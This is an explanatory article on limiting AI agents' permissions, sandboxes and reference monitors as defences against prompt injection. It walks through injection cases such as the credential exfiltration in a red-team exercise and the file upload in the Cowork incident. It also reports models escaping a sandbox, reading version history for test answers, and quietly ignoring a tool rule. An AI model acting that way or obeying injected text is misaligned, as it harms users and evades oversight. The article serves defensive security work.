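# Limiting what AI agents can do as a security control: limits that are too tight, limits that are too loose, and the difficulty of choosing them

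## Background: agents, permissions and sandboxes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or an email account. A capability limit is a restriction on what the agent can do, and software outside the model enforces it. The limit might be a list of folders that the agent may open, or a password that works for one database and no other. (AI researchers often use "capability" for a model's skill. In "capability limit" the word keeps its older sense from computer security, a permission or right of access, and the plain word for skill is "ability".)

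Security engineers limit what an agent can do because nobody can verify how a model will behave by inspecting it. These limits are hard to set because tight ones stop the agent from doing legitimate work, loose ones leave it able to do serious harm, and a general-purpose agent may need quite different permissions from one hour to the next.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that work on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. One of their examples is a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, gives a short account of the loop, which for this task would run as follows:

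1. The user states the task in ordinary language.
2. Software around the model sends it the conversation so far, together with a list of the tools it can call.
3. The model replies with text. If the reply is a tool call, here a request to search the mailbox, the outside software carries out the search.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next call. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer instead of a call.

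The model produces text and does not access the mailbox directly. A tool call is a request that other software can carry out or refuse, and capability limits depend on this separation between request and action.

Step 4 is the weak point, because the emails enter the same conversation as the user's instructions and the model receives both as text. Prompt injection is text that steers an agent against its user's wishes, often found in material the agent reads during a task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the bug reports on a software project, and a stranger has written in one of them that AI assistants should summarise in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the injection has worked. This example is harmless, but the stranger could use the same method to tell the agent to send them private files.

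An agent can't ignore every instruction it comes across, because it needs some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour and is supposed to. Likewise, an agent that sets out to summarise one bug report may find that the report depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. In their view, an injection differs from a useful adjustment in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have little reliable information about where an instruction came from.

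### Where harm comes from

Prompt injection starts with an outsider, but an agent can do damage without one. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sorts the risks by origin in *How we contain Claude across products*:

- The user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. A careless user might tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it.
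- The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Weaker models tend to misread a situation and make obvious errors. Stronger ones err less often but are better at finding ways around a restriction: Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and look through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.
- An outside attacker may reach the agent through its tools, files or network connection, either by prompt injection or by a conventional attack on the software that runs the agent.

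Any of these can cause the same loss. An agent might delete a file because the user named the wrong one, because the model misread the request, or because a stranger's bug report contained an instruction to delete it. Removing the agent's ability to delete files prevents the deletion in all three cases, and whoever sets the limit doesn't have to predict the cause. Anthropic similarly argues that passwords and keys can't leak from an agent's environment if they never enter it, whoever is at fault.

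### Least privilege

A permission is a right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, represent it as an operation paired with a resource, so reading a file and changing it are two permissions. An agent's grant is the set of permissions it holds at a given time. The policy is the set of rules that determine which operations are allowed.

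The usual guidance on how much permission to grant comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out eight design principles. Computer security courses still teach them, and the lecture slides in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduce the original page. Under one of these, the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

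Another of their eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should start from no access and add permissions, instead of starting from full access and listing exceptions. A mistake in the first design tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of exceptions tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed in normal use until someone exploits it. Limits that are too tight are therefore usually easier to notice than limits that are too loose.

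Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job is. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the developer of a phone app knows this, because the app performs a fixed set of tasks, and its permissions can be based on them. An agent's job is whatever the user asks it to do. In their example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The narrowest permissions sufficient for this request would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request.

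### Reference monitors, sandboxes and capabilities

A policy has no effect until a component enforces it. This component, called the reference monitor, checks each operation against the policy before it happens. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* likewise describes the policy as a specification and the monitor as the mechanism that enforces it.

The idea of a reference monitor took shape in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's conclusion that such a machine had to withstand a malicious user who could write and run arbitrary programs on it. A reference monitor must therefore handle every operation, be protected from changes by unauthorised people or programs, and be simple enough for people to inspect it and establish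 that it works. An AI agent poses roughly the same problem as that user, because nobody can guarantee that its requests are safe.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs the code inside can reach. The operating system enforces the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, code inside it can read files, but it can write only within the project's folder and has no network access. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is meant to stop an agent influenced by a prompt injection from stealing the user's login keys or contacting an attacker's server.

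A sandbox of this kind controls the machine that the agent's code runs on, but not what a remote service does when it receives a valid request. If the policy lets the agent contact an email provider, and the agent has the password to an account there, what the agent can do with the mail depends on the access that password gives. Engineers therefore also restrict the credentials.

"Capability" also has a stricter technical meaning: an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has "unforgeable ticket". Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), show what the combination achieves with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command shell passes the copying program two names, and the program has to look them up itself. For that it needs the right to open any file the user might name, which means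 all of the user's files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and hands the program a reference to each. The program needs nothing else. (Unix in fact still runs `cat` with all the user's rights, but it could do this job without them.)

Like `cp`, many agents receive the name of a document or mailbox and a password that works for all of them. Alhindi instead built a team of agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls all access through capabilities. The team pays a firm's invoices, and the agent that reads suppliers' email has only one capability, for the inbox, so it can't make a payment even if an email tells it to.

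### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In their example, a program named Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, a system file, and a program named Bob does not. But Alice may send messages to Bob. If Alice sends copies of the file's text, Bob has authority to read the file, although Bob's permissions have not changed.

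Bob's authority thus depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour. An engineer who looks only at the permissions can conclude that Bob cannot reach the file if no chain of permitted contact connects him to it, and that he might if one does. If the engineer also knows that Alice's code never forwards the file, they can rule out access through her. They cannot do this when Alice is an AI model, because the model is an opaque component, one whose behaviour nobody can predict or verify by inspection. An engineer who wants a guarantee then has to assume that the agent may pass anything it can read to anyone it can write to.

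Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. An agent might have permission to edit only one file, but if a server later runs that file using the server's own passwords, the agent's authority extends to whatever those passwords give access to.

### A coding assistant on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories. A repository also has issues, which are bug reports and requests, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Agents can work with GitHub through a program named the GitHub MCP server, which offers the site's operations as tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for how agents find and call tools.)

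Parkinson and colleagues use a coding assistant of this sort as their running example. Its user connects it with a classic personal access token, a string that works like a password, and gives the token a broad scope named `repo`. This gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 write tools, which can change something on the site. The tools work on any repository the user can access, which in the example configuration means 50 repositories, 48 of them private. According to the server's documentation (GitHub, 2026), the write tools can push files, delete a file, merge a pull request or create a new repository, among other things.

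The tool list and the token are separate limits. Since January 2026, the server has hidden tools that a classic token's scopes don't allow (GitHub, 2026), but restricting the tool list doesn't restrict the token. A user can start the server in read-only mode, which withholds every tool that writes, yet a token with write access would still let any other program that obtained it write. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens, which users can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions.

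The assistant has three tasks, one after another.

**Summarise one repository's issues.** This takes two read-only tools on one repository. A close-fitting token is possible: when GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, its example was one that can read issues but not the repository's code. (Such a token can still read every public repository on the site.)

With the classic token, this modest task can also give outsiders authority beyond their permissions. A stranger who files an issue has no permission to read the user's private code. But the agent reads the issue, can read the private repositories, and can open a public pull request, so the stranger may have authority to read that code through the agent. Alhindi recounts an attack of this kind. GitHub (2025) offers a partial remedy, a lockdown mode that withholds text in public repositories if its author lacks the right to change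 the code. On a project whose bug reports come mostly from outside users, that would withhold most of the text the agent is meant to summarize.

**Fix a failing build.** A build is the automatic process that turns code into a working program and tests it. The agent now has to read the code and write a correction, which the issues-only token doesn't allow. The build's log would also help, but the server's default set, which includes dozens of tools that the agent doesn't need for this task, doesn't include the one that fetches logs.

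The agent may need to change a second repository, for example because the fault is in a shared library that the user keeps there. A fine-grained token for the first repository doesn't allow this, whatever permissions it has. The classic token does, but it also gives the agent the same access to the user's other 48 repositories.

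## Why limits are treated as the main defence for an opaque model

The user of the GitHub assistant could keep the classic token and write in the agent's instructions that it must leave the other 48 repositories alone. This would probably work most of the time, but security engineers would rather replace the token with a narrower one. Inspection can't confirm that a model will always obey, and testing shows only how often it obeyed during the test. An attacker who fails can try again with different wording, and needs to succeed only once. If the token doesn't cover a repository, GitHub will reject any request to change that repository, whatever text the model produces.

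Two incidents in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), its report on how it tested the model, show the difference between an instruction and a limit. In one, the model had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. When its regular web tool couldn't open a site, the model reasoned that applying the rule there would be absurd, used a command-line tool, and didn't tell the user. In the other, an earlier version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a method similar to one that another Claude model had exploited in training. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the same flaw. Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

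### The model as part of the trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base, or TCB, is the set of parts that its security depends on. If those parts behave correctly, the system's security guarantees hold even when everything else misbehaves, so an attacker must not be able to influence them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. Engineers can build other defences that rely on this.

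An engineer who relies on a model to refuse harmful requests makes the model part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components on which the system's security depends. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a "probabilistic and opaque" TCB and compare it to a no-execute bit that works only some of the time. If a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program enforces its policy, but nobody can prove this of a language model. Attackers also have more room to search than they do with a processor, which accepts a fixed list of instructions. A model converts text into numbers that vary continuously, and an attacker can use optimisation software to find harmless-looking wording that leads to the wrong action.

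The 99% rate can also vary. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a prohibition learned in training holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and their context. The rate a developer measures on its own test inputs may therefore not hold for inputs chosen by an attacker.

Capability limits take the model out of the trusted computing base (TCB), but only for the operations they cover. In Alhindi's invoice system, the claim that the email-reading agent can't make a payment depends on the seL4 kernel and on how the engineer distributed the capabilities, so it would be true with any model. Whether the agent reads the invoice amounts correctly still depends on the model. Software can sometimes check that kind of judgement against information the attacker doesn't control. Christodorescu and colleagues mention SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps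 to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings, but they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

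1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. At about 700 attempts, that chance passes 50%.

Anthropic reported a single-attempt success rate of roughly 0.1% against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has already failed, the rate was 5–6%, well below the 9.5% that the formula predicts. Rounding could explain the whole gap, since "roughly 0.1%" might be 0.06% rounded up, which gives 5.8%. But other published results also fall below the formula's predictions, some by far more than rounding could explain. In the table below, the figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last three rows come from the Opus 5 system card.

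| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that the formula assumes the same p everywhere, while in practice some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has broken an easy scenario, further successes there don't add to the number of broken scenarios. Suppose that an attack works one time in 50 in 5% of scenarios, and never works in the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts break only 4.3% of the scenarios. (Adaptation pushes the other way, because an attacker who learns from failures raises p along the way.)

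Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 in coding tasks fit this explanation. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and without extra safeguards 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if every attempt had the same chance of success. In a similar test, where the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14.

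The formula therefore overstates what retries achieve in most deployments, but the average rate badly understates the danger in the few that resemble that one vulnerable scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. A company that deploys an agent can't easily tell whether its own setup is closer to that scenario or to one of the other 13.

Real attackers usually get fewer attempts than testers do. Anthropic notes that they typically can't practise on the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can spread the attempts over many agents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads the email has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker will succeed twice on average. That average holds whether or not the agents'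 responses are independent, but if they all run on the same model, they may respond alike, and the actual number of successes could be zero or very large.

Attack success rates have been falling quickly. In the coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 with the same settings succeeded 7.03% of the time, more than twelve times the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the benchmark behind the last three rows of the table. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were more mixed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content, the usual route for attacks on agents.

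That benchmark grew out of a public competition. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that some attacks succeeded against every model. Gray Swan and its partners then built the benchmark with new scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. A fixed collection like this is useful for comparing models but can make newer ones look more secure than they are. Anthropic warns that a model may resist known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

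### An attack that arrives through the user

Hostile instructions can also reach an agent through its user, not only through material it reads. In February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker in an internal Anthropic exercise emailed an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to collect login credentials from the computer and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

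The attacks behind the 96% and 0.1% success rates were very different, and the models may have been too, but the gap shows that an engineer can infer little about one kind of input from the rate on another. According to Anthropic, its model-level defences failed because they use the user's intentions as their reference point. Here the instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same with the same script. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack: a network limit that blocks the upload regardless of anyone's intent, and a file limit that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

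The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Anthropic repeated a single prompt, and the model's existing training didn't stop it, but other training might. A developer could teach a model to question any request to send credentials to an unfamiliar server, even one from its user. But users sometimes have good reasons for such requests, so a model that always refused would get in their way. A model that judged each case would again be right only some of the time.

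The limits would have worked because this kind of setup work needed neither those credentials nor that server. If a legitimate task had required both, a limit that allowed the task would also have allowed the theft.

### How widely the position is shared

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, similarly recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task at hand. In one example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository, and text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" in this case. It recommends that the repository's own rules block the unsafe changes and that the agent be allowed to propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change stays out of the live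 product.

OpenAI's guide also covers checks by a second model, which can notice something ambiguous and recommend that a person look at it. OpenAI says these advisory checks should never be the only protection against an outcome that must not happen automatically. It suggests comparing deployments by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision. An engineer can estimate this without predicting what the model will do.

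Both companies have an interest in advising strict limits, because the advice leaves much of the work with the customer. OpenAI also says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Still, the advice is more credible because a company that sells models gains little by telling buyers not to depend on a model's judgement.

Support for limits also extends beyond the two companies. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety that led to a list of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, with input from leading developers. Least privilege comes first, but the other nine include auditability, resilience to attack and human oversight, so the list supports limits as one measure among several.

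Practice has been slower to change. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that by default could call any connected tool at any time and had full access to all the user's data.

### The case for relying on the model as well

Few people argue that agents need no limits, but they disagree about how much to rely on limits and how much on the model's own resistance to attack. The case for relying more on the model has become stronger. In August 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against prompt injection (quoted in Willison, 2025). In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Both statements can be true, because a system that is very hard to attack may still not be secure.

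The best evidence for Cherny's view comes from web browsing. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. They succeeded in none when Anthropic added auto mode, which combines detectors that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder called this near immunity in Anthropic's own software, while noting OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of such scenarios (at 95% confidence). That risk may be acceptable for an agent that compares hotel prices but not for one that can empty a bank account.

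Christodorescu and colleagues have doubts about models as a foundation, but they still want developers to combine more robust models with limits. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. One reason to use both is that training mainly lowers the likelihood, while limits cap the damage. As companies give agents wider access, the possible damage grows, so the likelihood must fall to keep the overall risk the same. Sometimes a developer can't lower the risk enough by either route. For example, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great.

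Limits also leave the model to choose which permitted operations to perform. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier may be approved and the amount within the agent's spending limit, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. A payment limit can't distinguish this renewal from a routine invoice. OpenAI proposes defining the agent's task more narrowly and requiring separate approval for new commitments, but someone has to anticipate the problem to write that rule. A model that identifies a new commitment and requests approval first can help in cases nobody anticipated.

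In some settings, no suitable limit is available because the agent needs broad access to be useful. Anthropic says that model-level defences then have to compensate, and that it designed auto mode for this purpose. In Claude Code, auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they take effect and misses roughly one in six.

Finally, the software that enforces a limit can have flaws. The sandbox that stopped the early version of Opus 5 worked because it didn't have one particular flaw, and a model that rarely looks for flaws tests the sandbox less often. Suppose a model tries to escape in one session out of 10,000, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Escapes then occur in one session per million, a lower rate than either the model or the sandbox would achieve alone. This calculation assumes the two rates are unrelated, which may be optimistic. As models get better at finding ways around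 restrictions, a newer one might try less often but succeed more often.

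## How a limit is enforced, and where enforcement breaks

The GitHub assistant has fixed the broken build and asks its command-line tool to run `git push`, which sends the changes from the user's computer to the repository on GitHub. Depending on the setup, up to six checks can stop this request, each at a different point along the way and based on different information about what is happening.

### Six places to refuse one call

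The earliest check is the tool list. If the software around the model offers no command-line tool and refuses calls to tools it doesn't offer, a request to run a command stops there. This check uses only the tool's name. That is enough for a tool that does one thing, such as reading an issue, but not for a command line, which can run almost any program on the computer.

An argument check examines the rest of the request, so it could allow `git push` to one branch and refuse every other command. But the text of a command doesn't determine what the command will do. Git runs the repository's `pre-push` script, if there is one, before it uploads anything, and that script can do whatever the user's account allows. Similarly, a path that appears to lie inside the project can lead outside it through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. Anthropic warns that the check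 is worthless unless the software follows such links before checking the path.

The operating-system sandbox applies its rules when a program asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, so the command's wording doesn't matter. The same rules apply to git and to the `pre-push` script. But the sandbox has no information about purpose, so it treats writing a corrected build file the same as writing a sabotaged one to the same path. Claude Code has another weakness, which is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user who clicks "allow", can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

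Containers, a common form of sandbox, share the kernel of the computer they run on, so an attack on a flaw in that kernel could expose the whole machine, according to the technology news site The Stack. Google's gVisor makes this harder by handling many of a program's requests before they reach the real kernel. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the simulation. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared. Companies evaluating Cowork found that this isolation also prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve logs afterwards but can't monitor the activity live.

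A network filter compares the destination of each connection with a list of approved addresses. Uploading to the user's repository requires access to github.com, but a filter that checks only the address can't distinguish that repository from a stranger's. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, whose filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic fixed this with a filter that reads each request and allows only those with the session's own key.

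Finally, GitHub checks the token. Of all the checks, this one is the most closely tied to what the operation does, because GitHub has the name of the repository and the kind of change. But GitHub can't tell whether the user, the agent or a thief sent the request. Anthropic's servers can't tell either, so the company put its new filter inside the virtual machine, where the software can identify which key belongs to the session.

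### Complete mediation

These checks help only if no request can go around them, because one unchecked route can defeat an otherwise perfect policy. Saltzer and Schroeder named this requirement complete mediation, which means the system must check every access to every resource.

When a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust its folder, but it used to read the project's settings before asking. Those settings could contain commands that ran automatically, so a developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could run the stranger's code before answering the question. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the settings.

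A check can also fail because the attacker can reach it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar ones: IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code is well placed to change or skip the checks. Several of the agents' protections failed against attackers of modest ability. Security was a main goal of both IronClaw and NemoClaw, so neglect doesn't explain the result. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws.

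### From clicks to web requests

A monitor can check every event and still fail if the events mean too little on their own. Some agents use a web browser as a person does, by clicking and typing. A rule that lets such an agent click at the coordinates (246, 1023) is useless, because a click there might open an email on one page and delete one on another. The policy concerns emails and purchases, but the monitor receives clicks. Computer scientists call this mismatch the semantic gap.

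Christodorescu and colleagues trace the problem to missing layers. On a phone, the operating system stands between an app and a protected service such as the camera, and a permission at that boundary has a clear meaning. An agent turns a sentence directly into a tool call, so a check on tool calls may have nothing meaningful to evaluate.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a rule in the agent's browser tools blocked the command for going directly to Hacker News, a discussion site. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

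Their own system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Any series of clicks that places an order on Amazon makes the browser send a request to the address that handles orders. A file called an agent sitemap gives each such request a name that describes what it does, such as "PlaceOrder". Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to write this file. A policy can then use these names to let the agent, for example, view the cart and place an order if the total is at most $50.

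Checking web requests doesn't close the gap completely. The total of an Amazon order appears on the page but not in the request that places the order, so ceLLMate has to copy it from the page beforehand. That copy may be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately. The $50 rule also permits two orders of $49, unless the policy includes a counter. Any action missing from the sitemap stays as unprotected as before. ceLLMate also doesn't interpret messages sent over WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

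To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that stood in for a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a code-hosting site like GitHub. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it, but the scripts tried actions such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding an attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts, each of which needed an action outside the policy. The scripts covered every GitLab attack in the WASP benchmark. The test didn't include WASP's Reddit attacks, in which commenting is legitimate and the harm is mostly in what the comment says.

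### What a monitor can enforce

ceLLMate, the sandbox and the network filter all watch a program and intervene when it is about to break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program and halting it. He treats each run of the program as a sequence of steps, and shows that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions. Here P(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable:

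1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that the program could have had.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can make it acceptable. If P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. A run that breaks the policy does so after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

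Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Roughly, they require that some definite bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program first reads a file, and from then on blocks any attempt to send.

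This monitor needs only its own current state, the step the program is about to take, and the rule, so it doesn't have to predict the program's behavior. It works the same way for a ten-line script and for an AI agent whose plans nobody can work out, which is why such limits suit opaque components.

The second condition is needed because the monitor doesn't predict what the agent will do next. If an agent plans to delete a file and restore it a moment later, the monitor can't rely on the restoration, so a policy that forbids losing the file has to forbid the deletion.

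Some reasonable policies aren't safety properties, so a monitor can't enforce them exactly. For example, the user of the GitHub assistant wants private code to have no influence on what the agent posts in public. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have posted if the private code had been different, but the monitor observes only the actual run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no public posts after the agent reads a private repository. That rule stops the leak but also blocks harmless posts. A stricter rule can always be substituted, but Schneider notes that the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing.

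A monitor can't force software to act. Once a customer has paid, for example, it can stop a shop's software from doing anything except delivering the order, but it can't make the software deliver. A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. It can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time from passing.

Schneider's monitors end the program at the first violation, whereas an agent usually receives an error message and continues. Schneider argues that letting the program continue doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce, though later researchers showed that monitors able to insert and suppress steps can enforce somewhat more. In practice, continuing lets the agent try another route, which the policy may not cover. As Schneider points out, the rule about sending works only if whoever wrote it has identified every way to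 send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system.

### The cost of enforcing and the cost of choosing

A monitor adds overhead both when it detects a relevant step and when it decides whether the rule allows that step. Schneider explains that checking every machine instruction could add a lot of overhead, while checking file access adds little because the operating system already handles every file request.

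Checking web requests also adds little delay. Meng and colleagues timed a series of 11 page visits on GitLab, which took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate. The series took 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with 100 entries in the sitemap and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. The larger delay is about a fifth of a second per page, and the agent typically spends far more time waiting for its model.

These figures apply to a policy that already exists. To create one, someone has to describe the website and decide which actions the task needs. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap, which covers 51 operations, by hand. To decide which actions to allow, they had a language model read the user's request and select from prewritten policies. They tested three leading models of late 2025 on 209 tasks in shopping, travel and code hosting. Each model chose exactly the right set of policies at least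 94% of the time in every category. Some shopping tasks also required a value, such as a spending limit, and the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of those cases.

ceLLMate enforces a wrongly chosen policy as quickly and reliably as the right one, so it asks the user to confirm the policy before enforcing it.

### The seL4 experiment

Alhindi's seL4 study measures what enforcement achieves when the permissions are already well chosen. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. Alhindi ran the agent in an isolated compartment on seL4 and the simulated world on an ordinary computer. Each function, such as checking a balance or sending money, had its own channel, and the kernel refused any call that the agent's compartment had no capability for.

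The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The tasks came from AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat sets, with 249 cases that included an attack and 37 tasks that didn't. Alhindi ran each three times with two sets of permissions. One set let the agent use every function, and the other allowed only the functions its task needed. The model received the full list of functions under both sets, so its instructions were identical.

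| | All functions permitted | Only the task's functions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Attacks succeeded 52% of the time in the ordinary version of AgentDojo, which doesn't use the seL4 kernel. So moving the agent to seL4 made little difference until Alhindi restricted the agent's permissions.

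With restricted permissions, the kernel refused all 2,095 calls that misled agents made to functions they hadn't been granted. These refusals stopped 233 of the 358 attacks that had succeeded before. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the injected text that time. The attacks that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task required. About half of them used `send_money`, which the agent had been granted to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient.

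The 7% partly reflects the model, which didn't always carry out attacks that its permissions allowed. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed, as though the attacker controlled the agent's code. With all functions permitted, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With permissions restricted to fit each task, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%), and the other 67 again used only permitted functions. This test measures the limits better because its result doesn't depend on the model.

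The effect on legitimate work is less certain. Without an attack, the completion rate fell by ten percentage points, or about one in seven of the tasks the agent had been able to finish. Alhindi found that neither this drop nor the smaller one under attack was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.27 for both), but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss. Some tasks failed because the model, which could see the full list of functions, chose one that the task didn't need and the kernel blocked it.

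Alhindi set the permissions for each task, allowing the agent exactly the functions that appear in AgentDojo's reference solution. Users of a real agent have no such solution to copy. Alhindi calls this setup a best case, because someone who had to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks could then succeed.

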